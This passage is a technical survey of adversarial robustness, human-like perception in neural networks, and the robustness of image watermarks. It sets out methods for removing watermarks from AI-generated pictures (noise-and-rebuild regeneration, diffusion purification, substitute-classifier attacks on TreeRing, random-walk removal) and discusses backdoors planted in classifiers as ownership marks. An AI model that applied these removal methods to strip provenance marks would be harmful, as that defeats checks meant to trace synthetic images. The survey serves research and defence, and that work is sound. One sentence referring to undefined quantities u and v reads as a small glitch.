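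Metamers from early layers looked much like the original pictures. For standard networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained on larger datasets or without labels. When Feather and colleagues ran the experiment, three of their first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well models predict neural responses, so even networks that scored well on it produced metamers that people struggled to recognize.

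Some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, and Qian and colleagues note that metamers from robust networks were among those that improved. But in every network Feather and colleagues tested, people still found metamers from late layers much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Some changes that made metamers more recognisable did not improve robustness, so the two can vary separately.

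Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than required by the task. Adversarial training doesn't directly address this, because it penalises a network for responding too much to small changes, not for responding too little to large ones.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Robust networks are better than standard ones for controlling neurons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as models of neurons in face-responsive areas of the macaque inferior temporal cortex. The two networks predicted the neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well.

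The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, intended to move a neuron's response gradually from weak to strong. They showed the altered images to the monkey the next day. At the five most reliable recording sites, the correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network mainly changed the outlines of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur.

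A larger evaluation by the same group followed in 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarially trained models control neurons better than non-robust ones. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, it also found that good prediction doesn't ensure control, and that models which fail to control neurons tend to make finely detailed changes.

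A hypothetical linear case shows how a model can predict a neuron well and steer it badly. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, with a weight of 1. The model gives that pattern the right weight but also gives a fine pattern a weight of 3. Despite this error, the correlation between predicted and actual responses to natural photographs is above 0.999, because the coarse pattern varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the fine one with only 0.1.

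An attacker who follows the model's gradient puts most of the change into the fine pattern. For a change of size 1, the model's predicted response rises by √10 ≈ 3.2, but the neuron's actual response rises by only 0.3. A standard network may contain many such weights, and adversarial training reduces them because they make the network easy to attack.

This may help explain the weak correlations between neural scores and robustness in the survey by Hoak and colleagues, since scores based on natural pictures can miss the difference. It also suggests that the robust network may have succeeded because it prefers coarse patterns, which could improve control even if its other features differ from the monkey's.

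*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes a similar contrast in networks that predict brain responses. Changes based on robust networks were interpretable and also worked on other models, while those based on standard networks looked like noise.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against equating robustness with human-like perception. They used controversial stimuli, which are pictures that two models confidently label differently, so a person's answer can agree with at most one of them.

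Ordinary optimisation of pixels often produces pictures that people can't recognise at all. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For two models f and g and two labels A and B, they minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that model f gives label A for picture x. The sum is small only if both models are confident in their different labels. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, of which 128 set its random input and two set the mixture of the two classes. It kept whichever pictures scored best and needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not mislead it.

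The experiment used the four adversarially trained models from the earlier comparison of accuracy and robustness (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L). Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of labels and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, choosing one of the two labels and rating their confidence. Every picture received ten judgments. The table shows how often different predictions matched a person's choice.

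| Prediction | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Four models, on pictures aimed at them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same, only where all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% |
| The same, only where the person was certain | 48.0–52.6% |
| Majority of the other people, on pictures aimed at each model | 85.0–86.8% |
| Four models, on pictures aimed at other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all pictures | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
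| One other person, on all pictures | 81.3% |

People usually agreed about what the pictures showed, so ambiguity doesn't explain the models' low scores. Taking confidence into account helped only a little. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L then matched people weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the two transformers showed no significant match.

The experiment's design partly determines the first row. The two targeted models give opposite answers on every picture, so a person must agree with exactly one of them. The four models' scores therefore have to average 50%, however human-like the models are. Likewise, if researchers chose only pictures on which two particular people disagreed, those two would match a third person's choices 50% of the time on average.

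The experiment could have detected a model that stood out. When simulated people chose according to one model's preferences, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three at about 38% on average. No model scored close to 85% in the real experiment, so none of the four captures human categories much better than the others. The first row can't show how much all four differ from people.

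The results for the 17 further models are more informative, since none of them was used to create or select the pictures. All 17 did better than chance, and their average agreement with people was 14 percentage points lower than the agreement between two people. That average was 55% of the way from chance (50%) to human agreement. The models agreed with one another no better than they agreed with people (67.2%). But similar robust models disagree on these pictures, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

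Among the 17 models, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Among the original four, ResNet-101, the least robust, matched people significantly better than Swin-L, the most robust, on pictures aimed at other models, but the two were judged on different sets of pictures.

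The study included only adversarially trained models, so it doesn't test whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human perception. An earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte on small images suggests that it can. Where robust and non-robust models disagreed, people's judgements tended to be closer to the robust model's. The two findings are compatible if adversarial training moves a network towards human perception but leaves a large gap that further gains in robustness do little to close.

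Reznik and colleagues reconcile their results with the successes of Gaziv and Prince in a similar way. Adversarial training requires a network to keep its answer only within a small distance of natural training pictures, far smaller than the gap between two typical photographs. The training doesn't determine where "lion" should end and "golden retriever" begin in the space between these regions. The generated pictures can lie anywhere in that space. A network can therefore share some human sensitivities near photographs and still divide the rest of the space quite differently from humans.

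One suggestion is that classifiers based on image generators might draw more human-like boundaries between classes, because they learn what pictures of each class look like instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Earlier generative classifiers showed a human-like shape bias and made errors similar to people's, but nobody has yet tested whether their boundaries are more human-like at the scale of ImageNet.

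The study covers only models trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and training against other kinds of change might give different boundaries. It also used existing models with different architectures and training methods, so the cause of their differences in agreement is unclear. The hardest limitation to fix is that researchers can search for pictures that expose one network's peculiarities but can't run the same search on one person, who may have peculiarities that a comparison with the majority never reveals.

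## Theoretical arguments from perception to watermarks

Even the most robust networks still disagree with people about many pictures. A network that saw exactly what people see could help either those who read watermarks or those who want to remove them. There is an argument for each possibility, but no single work seems to make either argument in full, so both have to be assembled from separate results.

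### The hopeful argument

If a watermark detector relies only on features people can see, such as the shapes and positions of objects, an attacker has to change some of those features to make the detector miss a watermark, and people will notice the changes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to this argument in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*. They observe that watermarks tend to be more robust when they are more tightly bound to a picture's content. But they don't mention human vision, and a detector can respond to invisible details even when the mark affects the content.

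The hopeful argument also has a drawback, because a detector that ignores everything people can't see ignores invisible watermarks too. A detector that resists every change up to size ε must classify every picture within ε of the marked one as marked. The unmarked original must lie outside this region to avoid being flagged, so the mark must be larger than ε. To resist forgery as well, the detector must classify everything within ε of the original as unmarked. These two regions can't overlap, so the mark must be larger than 2ε. At the usual ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255, the mark would have to change at least one pixel value by more than eight brightness steps.

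The hopeful argument therefore needs a mark that people can see but don't recognise as a mark, such as the arrangement of clouds in a generated landscape. This is possible because viewers of a generated picture have no original to compare it with. In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) similarly consider departures from the original less of a problem for AI-generated pictures than for professional photography, where a mark should ideally be no stronger than camera noise.

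### The pessimistic argument

An invisible watermark, by definition, changes only what people don't perceive in a picture. An attacker with a perfect model of human vision could keep everything a person perceives and replace the rest with new, plausible content. The result would look the same to a person, and no detector could find the watermark, even with the key.

Watermark designers aim for u. Souček and colleagues multiply their mark at each pixel by an estimate of how large a change people would overlook there, which is large along edges and small in smooth areas such as sky. They also train a second network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, so that the marking network learns to avoid visible traces. The more of these traces the training removes, the less robust the mark becomes, until in the extreme no mark is left.

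Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come closest to the attacker's half of the argument in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. They suggest that image models trained on natural pictures preserve the picture but weaken the artificial watermark. An attacker may therefore need only a generator that produces believable detail, not a model of human vision.

In practice, u and v are hard to separate. Whether people notice a change depends on its size and its surroundings, so the attacker has no fixed list of details to discard. An attacker whose model wrongly predicts what people overlook will either leave part of the mark or visibly change the picture. The metamers of Feather and colleagues show that these errors can be large, since many pictures that a network treated as the same looked completely different to people. A more human-like model would make fewer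 such errors, so better models of human vision could help attackers as well as defenders.

### Random noise and a known pattern

A simple watermark shows why the attacker's knowledge matters. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. The owner draws a secret pattern w of the same length, made of random +1s and −1s, and adds it to the picture, which changes every value by one brightness step. *Lime* (2014) describes a classic scheme that also adds a noise-like pattern, with a strength setting that trades robustness against invisibility.

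To test a picture, the owner subtracts the original, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The total is 786,432 for an untouched marked picture and 0 for an unmarked one.

Now suppose an attacker adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every value. The noise changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of

10 × √786,432 ≈ 8,868

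The expected score is still 786,432, about 89 standard deviations above zero, so the detector will practically never fail to detect the mark, even though the noise is ten times as strong.

Someone who knows w can subtract it, which changes each value by one step, restores the original picture and brings the score to zero. This change is a tenth the size of the noise that failed. An attacker who subtracts a random guess at the pattern typically moves the score by only about 887, or 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with the secret pattern in place of the weights.

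The owner can still detect the mark without the original, although the picture's own content then acts as noise. If the picture's values typically differ from their average by 60 steps, a marked picture scores about 15 standard deviations above zero, which is still more than enough for detection.

Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. As argued earlier, no detector can withstand every one-step change to this picture, because the mark is only one step in size. The mark is safe only if the attacker can't find the right change, so the owner has to keep the key secret, just as the owner of a neural decoder has to protect its weights.

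### How much noise guarantees removal

Noise becomes a more serious threat when an attacker can repair the picture afterwards. Zhao and colleagues study attacks that add random noise to a picture, or to a neural network's compressed representation of it, and then rebuild a clean picture. How well this works depends on the ratio

r = L × Δ / σ

where Δ is the ℓ2 size of the mark and σ the standard deviation of the noise. L gives the effect of the representation on the mark, with values below 1 meaning that it shrinks the mark. Zhao and colleagues prove that a detector with a false-positive rate of a must miss at least this share of the marked pictures:

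Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The bound applies to any detector, including one with the key, because the rebuilding step can't restore information about the mark that the noise has destroyed.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a related bound on the sum of two error rates, the share of marked pictures missed and the share of unmarked pictures flagged. They replace Δ with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn the collection of unmarked pictures into the collection of marked ones. If the noise acts directly on the pixels and r is this distance divided by σ, the sum is at least

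1 − erf(r / 2√2)

where erf is the error function, another way of writing normal probabilities. The table shows both bounds.

| r | Marks missed at a 1% false-positive rate, at least | Sum of the two error rates, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 80% |
| 1 | 91% | 62% |
| 2 | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 89 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The last row is the ±1 pattern under noise of standard deviation 10. Its ℓ2 size is √786,432 ≈ 887, so r is 887/10 ≈ 89, and neither bound guarantees any errors. An attacker adding noise to the pixels would need a standard deviation of 887 steps to bring r down to 1, which is more than three times the full brightness range and too much for any denoiser to recover the picture.

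An attacker needs less noise to hide the mark if their model uses a representation that shrinks it. Suppose natural pictures vary along only 10,000 independent directions out of the 786,432, and the attacker's model keeps only those. Along these directions, the random pattern has a length of about 100 instead of 887. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 in each direction then gives r = 2, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate misses at least 63% of the marks. Averaged over the whole picture, this noise is only 5.6 steps per value, which is weaker than the noise that had no effect before. Real pictures are not this simple, but the example shows how much an attacker gains from knowing what natural pictures look like.

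Zhao and colleagues also prove that an invisible mark can't make the picture much harder to rebuild, so the mark can't be protected that way. If a denoiser reliably restores the unmarked picture from noise, it restores the marked one almost as reliably, provided r is small.

The guarantee is weaker if the representation enlarges the mark. Zhao and colleagues think this could happen because neural representations also have adversarial examples. A designer could align the mark with a small change to the image that moves its representation a long way. The mark would then resist attacks that use such a representation, but not attacks that operate on the pixels. In their tests of existing watermarks, the representations made the mark much smaller.

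A designer could also put the whole mark into the 10,000 directions that the attacker must preserve. The mark would keep its full length of 887, and r would be about 18 instead of 2. It would still change each value by only one step on average, so it might well be invisible. The pessimistic argument fails for such a mark unless the attacker can also resample the faint natural variation that carries it.

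### A random walk away from the mark

We can conclude little from the noise bounds about marks that greatly change a picture. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result for text and images from generative models. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They show that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even when the key is secret.

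In their setting, the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original. If the watermarked output is an essay, any other essay that would get the same grade will do. The attacker has two tools, which the proof treats as black boxes, or oracles:

- The quality oracle scores from 0 to 1 how well an output answers the prompt.
- The perturbation oracle makes a random change to an output, with at least some fixed chance of keeping its quality.

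The attacker repeatedly changes the output, rejecting any change that lowers the quality below that of the original. This produces a random walk through the set of good outputs. The proof assumes that the walk can reach every good output from every other and doesn't get stuck in a regular cycle. After enough steps, the current output hardly depends on the original, and so hardly depends on the watermark key. A detector with false-positive rate a flags such an output with probability at most about a, so the attacker succeeds with probability close to 1 − a.

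The simpler version of the theorem guarantees half this success rate, because it requires the walk to work only from starting outputs of at least median quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%. The general version, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates, replaces the median with an adjustable percentile, so the guarantee approaches 90% if the walk also works from lower-quality outputs.

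Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. Judging an output should be no harder than producing it, so a model that can write a good answer can probably recognise one. Watermarking also requires many good outputs to choose from. If a mathematical problem has only one correct answer, an attacker can't vary it, but the owner couldn't have watermarked it for the same reason.

They expect more capable models to help attackers, and give a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds an arbitrary condition that about one answer in N satisfies. A sufficiently capable model would have to return the only answer left, with no freedom to watermark it.

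The theorem bounds the number of attempts in terms of the mixing time, the number of steps the walk needs to become nearly independent of its starting point, but it doesn't show that this time is short for real pictures. Zhang and colleagues weakened two image watermarks with 100 accepted changes per picture, though they regard these results as preliminary. The results also don't show that the walk had mixed, since a mark can become undetectable long before the picture is independent of the original.

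How far the theorem applies to pictures depends on how quality is defined. Someone who wants any attractive beach scene can accept a different beach, but someone who wants to pass off a particular fake photograph of a politician needs an output that resembles the starting picture. The second attacker's walk therefore stays among lookalikes of that picture, and where it ends always depends on where it began. If the watermark is in the visible content, all the lookalikes may carry it, and the theorem doesn't rule out a robust watermark. An invisible watermark will be missing from some lookalikes, and the attacker may be able to reach them.

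### Semantic marks, spare capacity and limited attackers

Zhao et al. and Liu et al. both see semantic watermarks as a way forward. Zhao et al. report that TreeRing resisted their attack, although they concede that such a mark becomes somewhat visible. Saberi et al. also found that adding noise to an image and rebuilding it didn't defeat TreeRing. They then trained a substitute classifier on marked and unmarked images. Changes of at most 2/255 that fooled the substitute also fooled the real detector, so marked images usually scored lower than unmarked ones.

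TreeRing's mark changes a picture far more than this attack does, but its detector responds to details that people can't see. The hopeful argument requires a detector that responds only to visible content, and a semantic mark doesn't provide one by itself. The attack also shows that secrecy can fail without anyone stealing the key, because the marked pictures can reveal enough about the detector.

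Liu and colleagues try to bind the mark more closely to the content with a method called PAI. The user's key helps set the random noise from which an image generator starts, and slightly alters the first five of 50 generation steps. To check a picture, the owner runs the generator backwards with the key and compares the recovered noise with the expected noise. Liu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised generator, a wrong key always gives a larger average mismatch than the right one. This protects against people who claim a picture with a false key, but it doesn't show that nobody can remove the mark. The evidence on removal comes from their own tests, which assume that the key stays secret.

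They also point out that when a detector relies on a single score, lowering the threshold to catch damaged watermarks makes forgery easier, and raising it makes removal easier. PAI tries to avoid this trade-off by examining the direction of the mismatch as well as its size.

Another reply to the impossibility results is that pictures have far more room for hidden information than a short message needs. In information theory, the capacity of a noisy channel is the largest number of bits that it can carry reliably. For random noise, it is at most

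½ × log₂(1 + P/N) bits per value

where P is the average squared size of the mark and N that of the noise. In the ±1 example, P is 1 and N is 100, so the picture can carry about 5,600 bits. A message of 32 bits uses less than 1% of this.

Under the attack along 10,000 natural directions, a mark spread evenly over the picture has a capacity of only about three bits, while a mark of the same total strength confined to those directions has a capacity of more than 220. A short message could therefore survive if the designer knew which aspects of the picture the attacker had to preserve. The formula assumes that the picture's own content doesn't interfere and that the attacker only adds random noise. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows the key or can replace the variation that carries the message.

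A watermark that a determined attacker can remove may still be useful. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) accepts that such attackers can weaken watermarks, but notes that the marks survive ordinary editing, such as recompression and file format conversion. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can keep AI-generated material out of training data and make misinformation more expensive to produce. These uses still work if some watermarks are removed. However, a missing watermark would be poor evidence that a picture is genuine, because the people with the most reason to deceive are also the most likely to remove watermarks.

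### Watermarks in classifiers

One theorem directly connects watermarks with adversarial robustness, but it concerns marks in models, not in pictures. An owner can train a classifier to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs, and later use those inputs to recognise a stolen copy. Such hidden behaviour is known as a backdoor. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every classification task that is learnable with a given amount of computation allows at least one of three things:

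- A watermark, meaning that the owner can train an accurate classifier and write test questions that anyone who has taken it will often get wrong, even after trying to remove the mark. Someone who trained a model independently can answer them well.
- An adversarial defence, meaning that a defender can train an accurate classifier that either makes few errors on hostile questions or recognises the attack, without raising the alarm on ordinary data.
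- A transferable attack, meaning that an attacker can write questions that fool every defender with similar resources, whatever model the defender uses.

The questions in a watermark or a transferable attack must also be indistinguishable from ordinary data, because otherwise the other side could refuse to answer them.

The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner and a thief. If the thief has a good strategy for removing marks, a defender can use it to detect attacks. The defender trains a classifier and runs the thief's strategy on each set of incoming questions. If the strategy detects a test, or if its answers often differ from the classifier's, the defender flags the questions as an attack. If the thief has no good strategy, the owner's questions cause errors that the thief can't avoid. These questions are a watermark if independently trained models can answer them correctly,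 and a transferable attack if they fool those models too.

The watermark guarantee covers only thieves with less than roughly the square root of the owner's computing resources, and the defence guarantee likewise requires the defender to have roughly the square of the attacker's. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if an attacker can use T units of computation and a defence with T² fails, the task probably allows transferable attacks.

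The theorem allows a task to have both a watermark and robustness. Głuch and colleagues describe such tasks, although the watermark is secure only against thieves with little computing power. They also construct a task with a transferable attack, using encryption that lets people compute on data without decrypting it. The attacker hides a difficult question inside an encrypted example, which a defender can't tell from an ordinary one. The researchers also prove that any task with a transferable attack has a similar cryptographic structure, so it is unclear whether ordinary image classification allows such an attack.

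The theorem doesn't show whether a robust decoder can read an invisible picture watermark, because it covers a different problem. In the theorem, the signal is in the classifier's behaviour, and the thief controls the classifier. With a picture watermark, the owner hides the signal in the picture and controls the detector, while the attacker alters the picture. The two problems are only loosely similar. A backdoor mark and an invisible picture mark both rely on a response to something that other people overlook, and a defence against attacks may remove that response.

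### Perturbations that protect artwork

An artist can also use adversarial examples to protect a picture, by adding faint changes that make an AI model misread its style or content. The changes have to be invisible to people but still affect the model, so they work only while the model isn't robust to them, and a model that saw pictures as people do wouldn't be affected.

The artist is in a weaker position than the owner of a watermark, who chooses the detector and can keep its key secret. The artist has to fool someone else's model, which may not exist yet. Once the picture is public, the artist can't update the copies others have saved, while a model's developer can keep trying new methods on them.

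Developers can also clean the pictures before using them. Saberi and colleagues used diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then rebuilds it, against watermarks. They note that the technique began as a defence against adversarial examples. It can therefore remove an artist's protection as well as an owner's invisible mark.

The surveys give little reason to expect that greater accuracy alone will make standard models robust and so weaken this kind of protection. However, a developer who wants to use protected artwork can train a model for robustness directly.

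## Tests of image watermarks under attack

If the hopeful argument is right, a mark that is part of a picture's visible content should survive any attack that leaves the picture intact. Attackers should be able to remove invisible marks without visible damage if the pessimistic argument is right. Benchmarks test these predictions only indirectly, because they mostly use software instead of human viewers to judge the attacked pictures.

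### What the WARP benchmark measures

Abud and colleagues tested 26 watermarks that are added to a finished picture and six that are built into generation. They used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures, and ran 34 attacks of four kinds:

- ordinary distortions, such as compression, cropping and rotation;
- regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds the picture;
- purification, which includes methods for cleaning adversarial examples and restoring poor pictures;
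- erasure, meaning attacks that target watermarks specifically.

The main score is the share of marked pictures the detector still finds when it may flag only 0.01% of unmarked ones. Under the coin-flip assumption, a 30-bit message then needs 26 matching bits, or 87%. A 256-bit message needs only about 62%, because the share of matches in a long run of coin flips is rarely far from half. Longer messages can therefore be detected with a larger share of wrong bits. But ChunkySeal, with 1,024 bits, did no better than Pixel Seal with 256, probably because each bit of a longer message is harder to protect when the mark has to stay equally faint.

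Abud and colleagues tested the coin-flip assumption on 100,000 unmarked photographs, using one method with a 100-bit message. The decoded bits were not perfectly random, but the false alarm rates were close to the calculated ones. This is reassuring for that method, though a rate of 0.01% means only about ten false alarms in a sample of this size.

The average score is a poor guide to whether a mark would survive a determined attacker. Suppose a mark always survives nine attacks but never a tenth. Its average is 90%, but an attacker who tries all ten always removes it. AutoAttack avoids this problem by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails. WARP also leaves out attacks fully adapted to each watermark, and Abud and colleagues say such attacks could change the results.

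### Distortion and regeneration

Many recent watermarks survive moderate compression, blur and small crops. In a comparison of 24 methods on five image sets, the average detection rate was 59.0% on the smallest images (299 × 299 pixels) and 72.5% on the largest (2040 × 1300). The next table shows the average percentage of message bits the decoder misread, where 50% means none of the message is left.

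| Attack | Smallest pictures | Largest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the comparison | 20.8% | 14.7% |
| JPEG compression | 20% | 7% |
| Purification | 17.2% | 8.8% |
| Regeneration | 37.1% | 30.6% |

Most decoders shrink an image to between 224 and 512 pixels across before reading the watermark. This averages out fine changes, as in the multi-resolution defence, but it helps much less against regeneration attacks, which also replace coarser content.

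Many watermarks that survived every other distortion in the group failed when the image was rotated by 30 degrees. People have little trouble recognising a rotated photograph, but rotation changes most of its pixel values by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. A decoder could therefore resist every small change to pixel values and still fail on a rotated image. Watermarks with a built-in way to realign the image did better.

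Purification gave mixed results against watermarks. One diffusion-based method for cleaning adversarial examples was a fairly weak attack, though Saberi and colleagues had used the same kind of method to attack watermarks. Watermark decoders are trained to recover messages from noisy images, but most adversarial examples are not made to survive noise, so purification may remove an adversarial perturbation and still leave a watermark readable.

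Regeneration damaged watermarks the most, especially those added after generation. Some of the regenerated pictures got very high scores from software that rates a picture without comparing it to the original. But they differed considerably from the marked versions on LPIPS, which compares the activity that two pictures produce in a neural network.

These results support the pessimistic argument when an attacker only needs a good-looking picture. They are less conclusive when the attacker needs the same picture, because WARP didn't have people compare the versions from before and after the attack.

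### Watermarks built into generation

Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, which like TreeRing mark the generator's starting noise, survived regeneration much better than marks added to finished images. The starting noise influences the whole image, and a regenerated copy keeps much of the image's structure. Abud and colleagues conclude that only built-in marks reliably survive this kind of attack.

The marks did little harm to image quality. Abud and colleagues compared 5,000 marked pictures from each generator with unmarked ones, using FID, which measures how much a collection of pictures differs from real photographs. With five of the six marks, FID was slightly better than without a mark, and with MaXsive it rose from 25.27 to 25.41. FID compares whole collections, so it doesn't measure how much a mark changed any one picture.

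Liu and colleagues also report that PAI, which ties the mark to more of the generation process, verified ownership correctly in 98.43% of cases on average over 12 attacks, 37.25% better than earlier methods. They ran this test themselves, and the result isn't comparable with WARP's detection rates at 0.01%.

In results like these, marks that shape a picture's content last longer, which fits half of the hopeful argument. The results don't support the other half, that a detector with human-like vision would protect the mark, because detectors such as TreeRing's respond to details that people can't see.

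### Moving the picture instead of the boundary

Better training can make a watermark added after generation more robust. The usual approach trains the encoder and decoder together on attacked pictures. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* that this makes the decoder worse at reading unattacked pictures. The decoder shifts the boundaries between messages to handle attacked pictures, they argue, which puts some unattacked ones on the wrong side. In their tests, the MBRS method read only 93% of the bits correctly in unattacked photographs after joint training.

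Their alternative, AdvMark, starts from a trained encoder and decoder and has two stages:

1. An attack looks for changes of up to 20 brightness steps per value that scramble the decoded message. The encoder then learns to produce marked pictures that withstand the attack. The decoder is adjusted only when fewer than 95% of the bits survive.
2. An optimiser adjusts each marked picture directly so that the decoder can still read it after distortion or regeneration. It keeps the picture close to both the original and the result of stage 1, and stops if quality falls too low.

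Chen and colleagues prove that stage 2 can't undo all of the protection from stage 1 if it moves the picture only a little. If the stage 1 picture withstands every change up to size α, and stage 2 moves it by δ, the new picture withstands every change up to α − δ, because any such change leaves it within α of the stage 1 picture. But the proof assumes that α is known, and testing with attacks can only estimate it.

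The table shows the share of bits read correctly from photographs. The last column is a white-box attack on the decoder.

| Watermark | Untouched | JPEG | Regeneration | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 88% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| DADW | 100% | 82% | 54% | 52% |
| MBRS | 93% | 98% | 70% | 82% |
| VINE | 100% | 96% | 74% | 51% |
| AdvMark | 100% | 99% | 87% | 98% |
| AdvMark without stage 1 | – | 100% | 88% | 50% |
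| AdvMark without stage 2 | – | 88% | 54% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues report that AdvMark gains up to 29, 33 and 46 percentage points against distortion, regeneration and adversarial attacks, respectively. These gains are over HiDDeN and DADW, which perform poorly in these tests. Compared with the best competitor for each type of attack, AdvMark gains 1, 13 and 16 points.

The last two rows matter most for the claim that robustness to adversarial examples would protect a watermark. With stage 1 alone, the decoder reads 99% of the bits under the white-box attack but only 54% after regeneration, which is close to guessing. Robustness to small, targeted changes therefore gave this watermark almost no protection against an attacker who rebuilds the picture. With stage 2 alone, the decoder reads the bits well after regeneration but poorly under the white-box attack.

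A high share of correct bits also doesn't guarantee detection. AdvMark's 87% after regeneration is about 26 of 30 bits, which is the minimum needed for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so a detector set to that rate would probably miss many of the pictures. A version that puts 100 bits in larger pictures gets about 93 of them right after regeneration, well above the 69 needed for the same rate.

The 98% under the white-box attack may also overstate AdvMark's robustness. AdvMark typically changes each value by about 3.6 steps. Unless it changes some values by more than 20 steps, an attacker with the budget used in training could restore the original picture, leaving no message to read. In that case, the score would show only that this attack didn't find the change. Chen and colleagues also report no specific checks for gradient masking.

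### How the cost compares with that of robust classifiers

The jointly trained MBRS misreads 7% of the bits in unattacked images, which resembles the loss of clean accuracy in robust classifiers. Chen and colleagues make the same comparison, citing work on adversarial training in classifiers.

But their own results suggest another explanation. After joint training, MBRS reads 93% of the bits in untouched photographs, 98% after JPEG compression and 100% after added noise or blur. The decoder may do better on damaged photographs because its training included too few untouched ones. A classifier's robust accuracy, by contrast, can't exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. If the training mix is the cause, adding untouched photographs to it might remove much of the accuracy loss without AdvMark's two stages.

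Unlike a classifier, a watermarking system has an encoder, which lets its owner move an image further from the decision boundary before an attack. A classifier has to take photographs as they are, so nobody can first move a photograph of a dog further from the boundary with cats. The watermark's owner alters the image before the attacker sees it and also decides which patterns stand for which message. The main limit is how much alteration people will accept.

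Within a single method, this limit produces a clear trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained MBRS at three strengths:

| Typical change per value | Regeneration | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 steps | 60% | 72% |
| 6.3 steps | 70% | 82% |
| 10 steps | 78% | 89% |

The step sizes are converted from PSNR, a standard measure of the average squared difference between two pictures. AdvMark does better than all three versions with a change of only 3.6 steps, so a better design can make a watermark both more robust and less visible.

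Surveys of watermarks can therefore mislead in the same way as surveys of classifiers. In WARP, more robust methods tend to leave less visible marks, even though making any one mark fainter usually makes it less robust. Newer methods are often better on both measures. Exceptions include StegaStamp, which is among the most robust marks added after generation but changes the picture most.

### Measuring what people notice

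All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure visibility. Souček and colleagues argue that the usual measures are poor substitutes for human perception. Mean squared error, for example, treats a change in a clear sky the same as an equal change in grass. They criticize LPIPS on similar grounds, and say that many of these measures can give low values even when the watermark is plainly visible.

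Video Seal 0.0 has the best PSNR of the nine methods compared, equivalent to a typical change of about half a step, but its changes are concentrated in small areas, where people can easily see them. A model fitted to the results of a user study predicts how noticeable each method's changes are, on a scale where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice the difference. Video Seal 0.0 scores 1.07, while Pixel Seal scores 0.34 with a larger typical change.

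Pixel Seal is trained without a loss of this kind. It relies on the second network described earlier, which is trained to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, and on a map of where people would overlook changes. Souček and colleagues retrained the model with parts added, removed or changed. "Combined edits" here means cropping, compression and a brightness change applied together.

| Version | Bits read after combined edits | Visibility score |
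|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 94% | 0.44 |
| With a small squared-error loss | 91% | 0.41 |
| Without the second network | 97% | 0.96 |
| Without the map | 97% | 1.34 |
| Mark amplified for the second network | 86% | 0.30 |
| Trained at low resolution | 68% | 0.45 |

Adding a squared-error loss with a small weight barely changed either measure. At ten times that weight, the model learned no watermark. Such a loss can therefore make training fail, but the experiment doesn't show that removing it made the mark less visible. Souček and colleagues didn't run the same test with LPIPS.

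The map and the second network made the mark less visible but lowered the bits read by about three points. Amplifying the mark for the second network made it even less visible but lowered the bits read by another eight points. The pessimistic argument predicts this trade-off. The loss was modest in these tests, but the edits were ordinary and included no regeneration.

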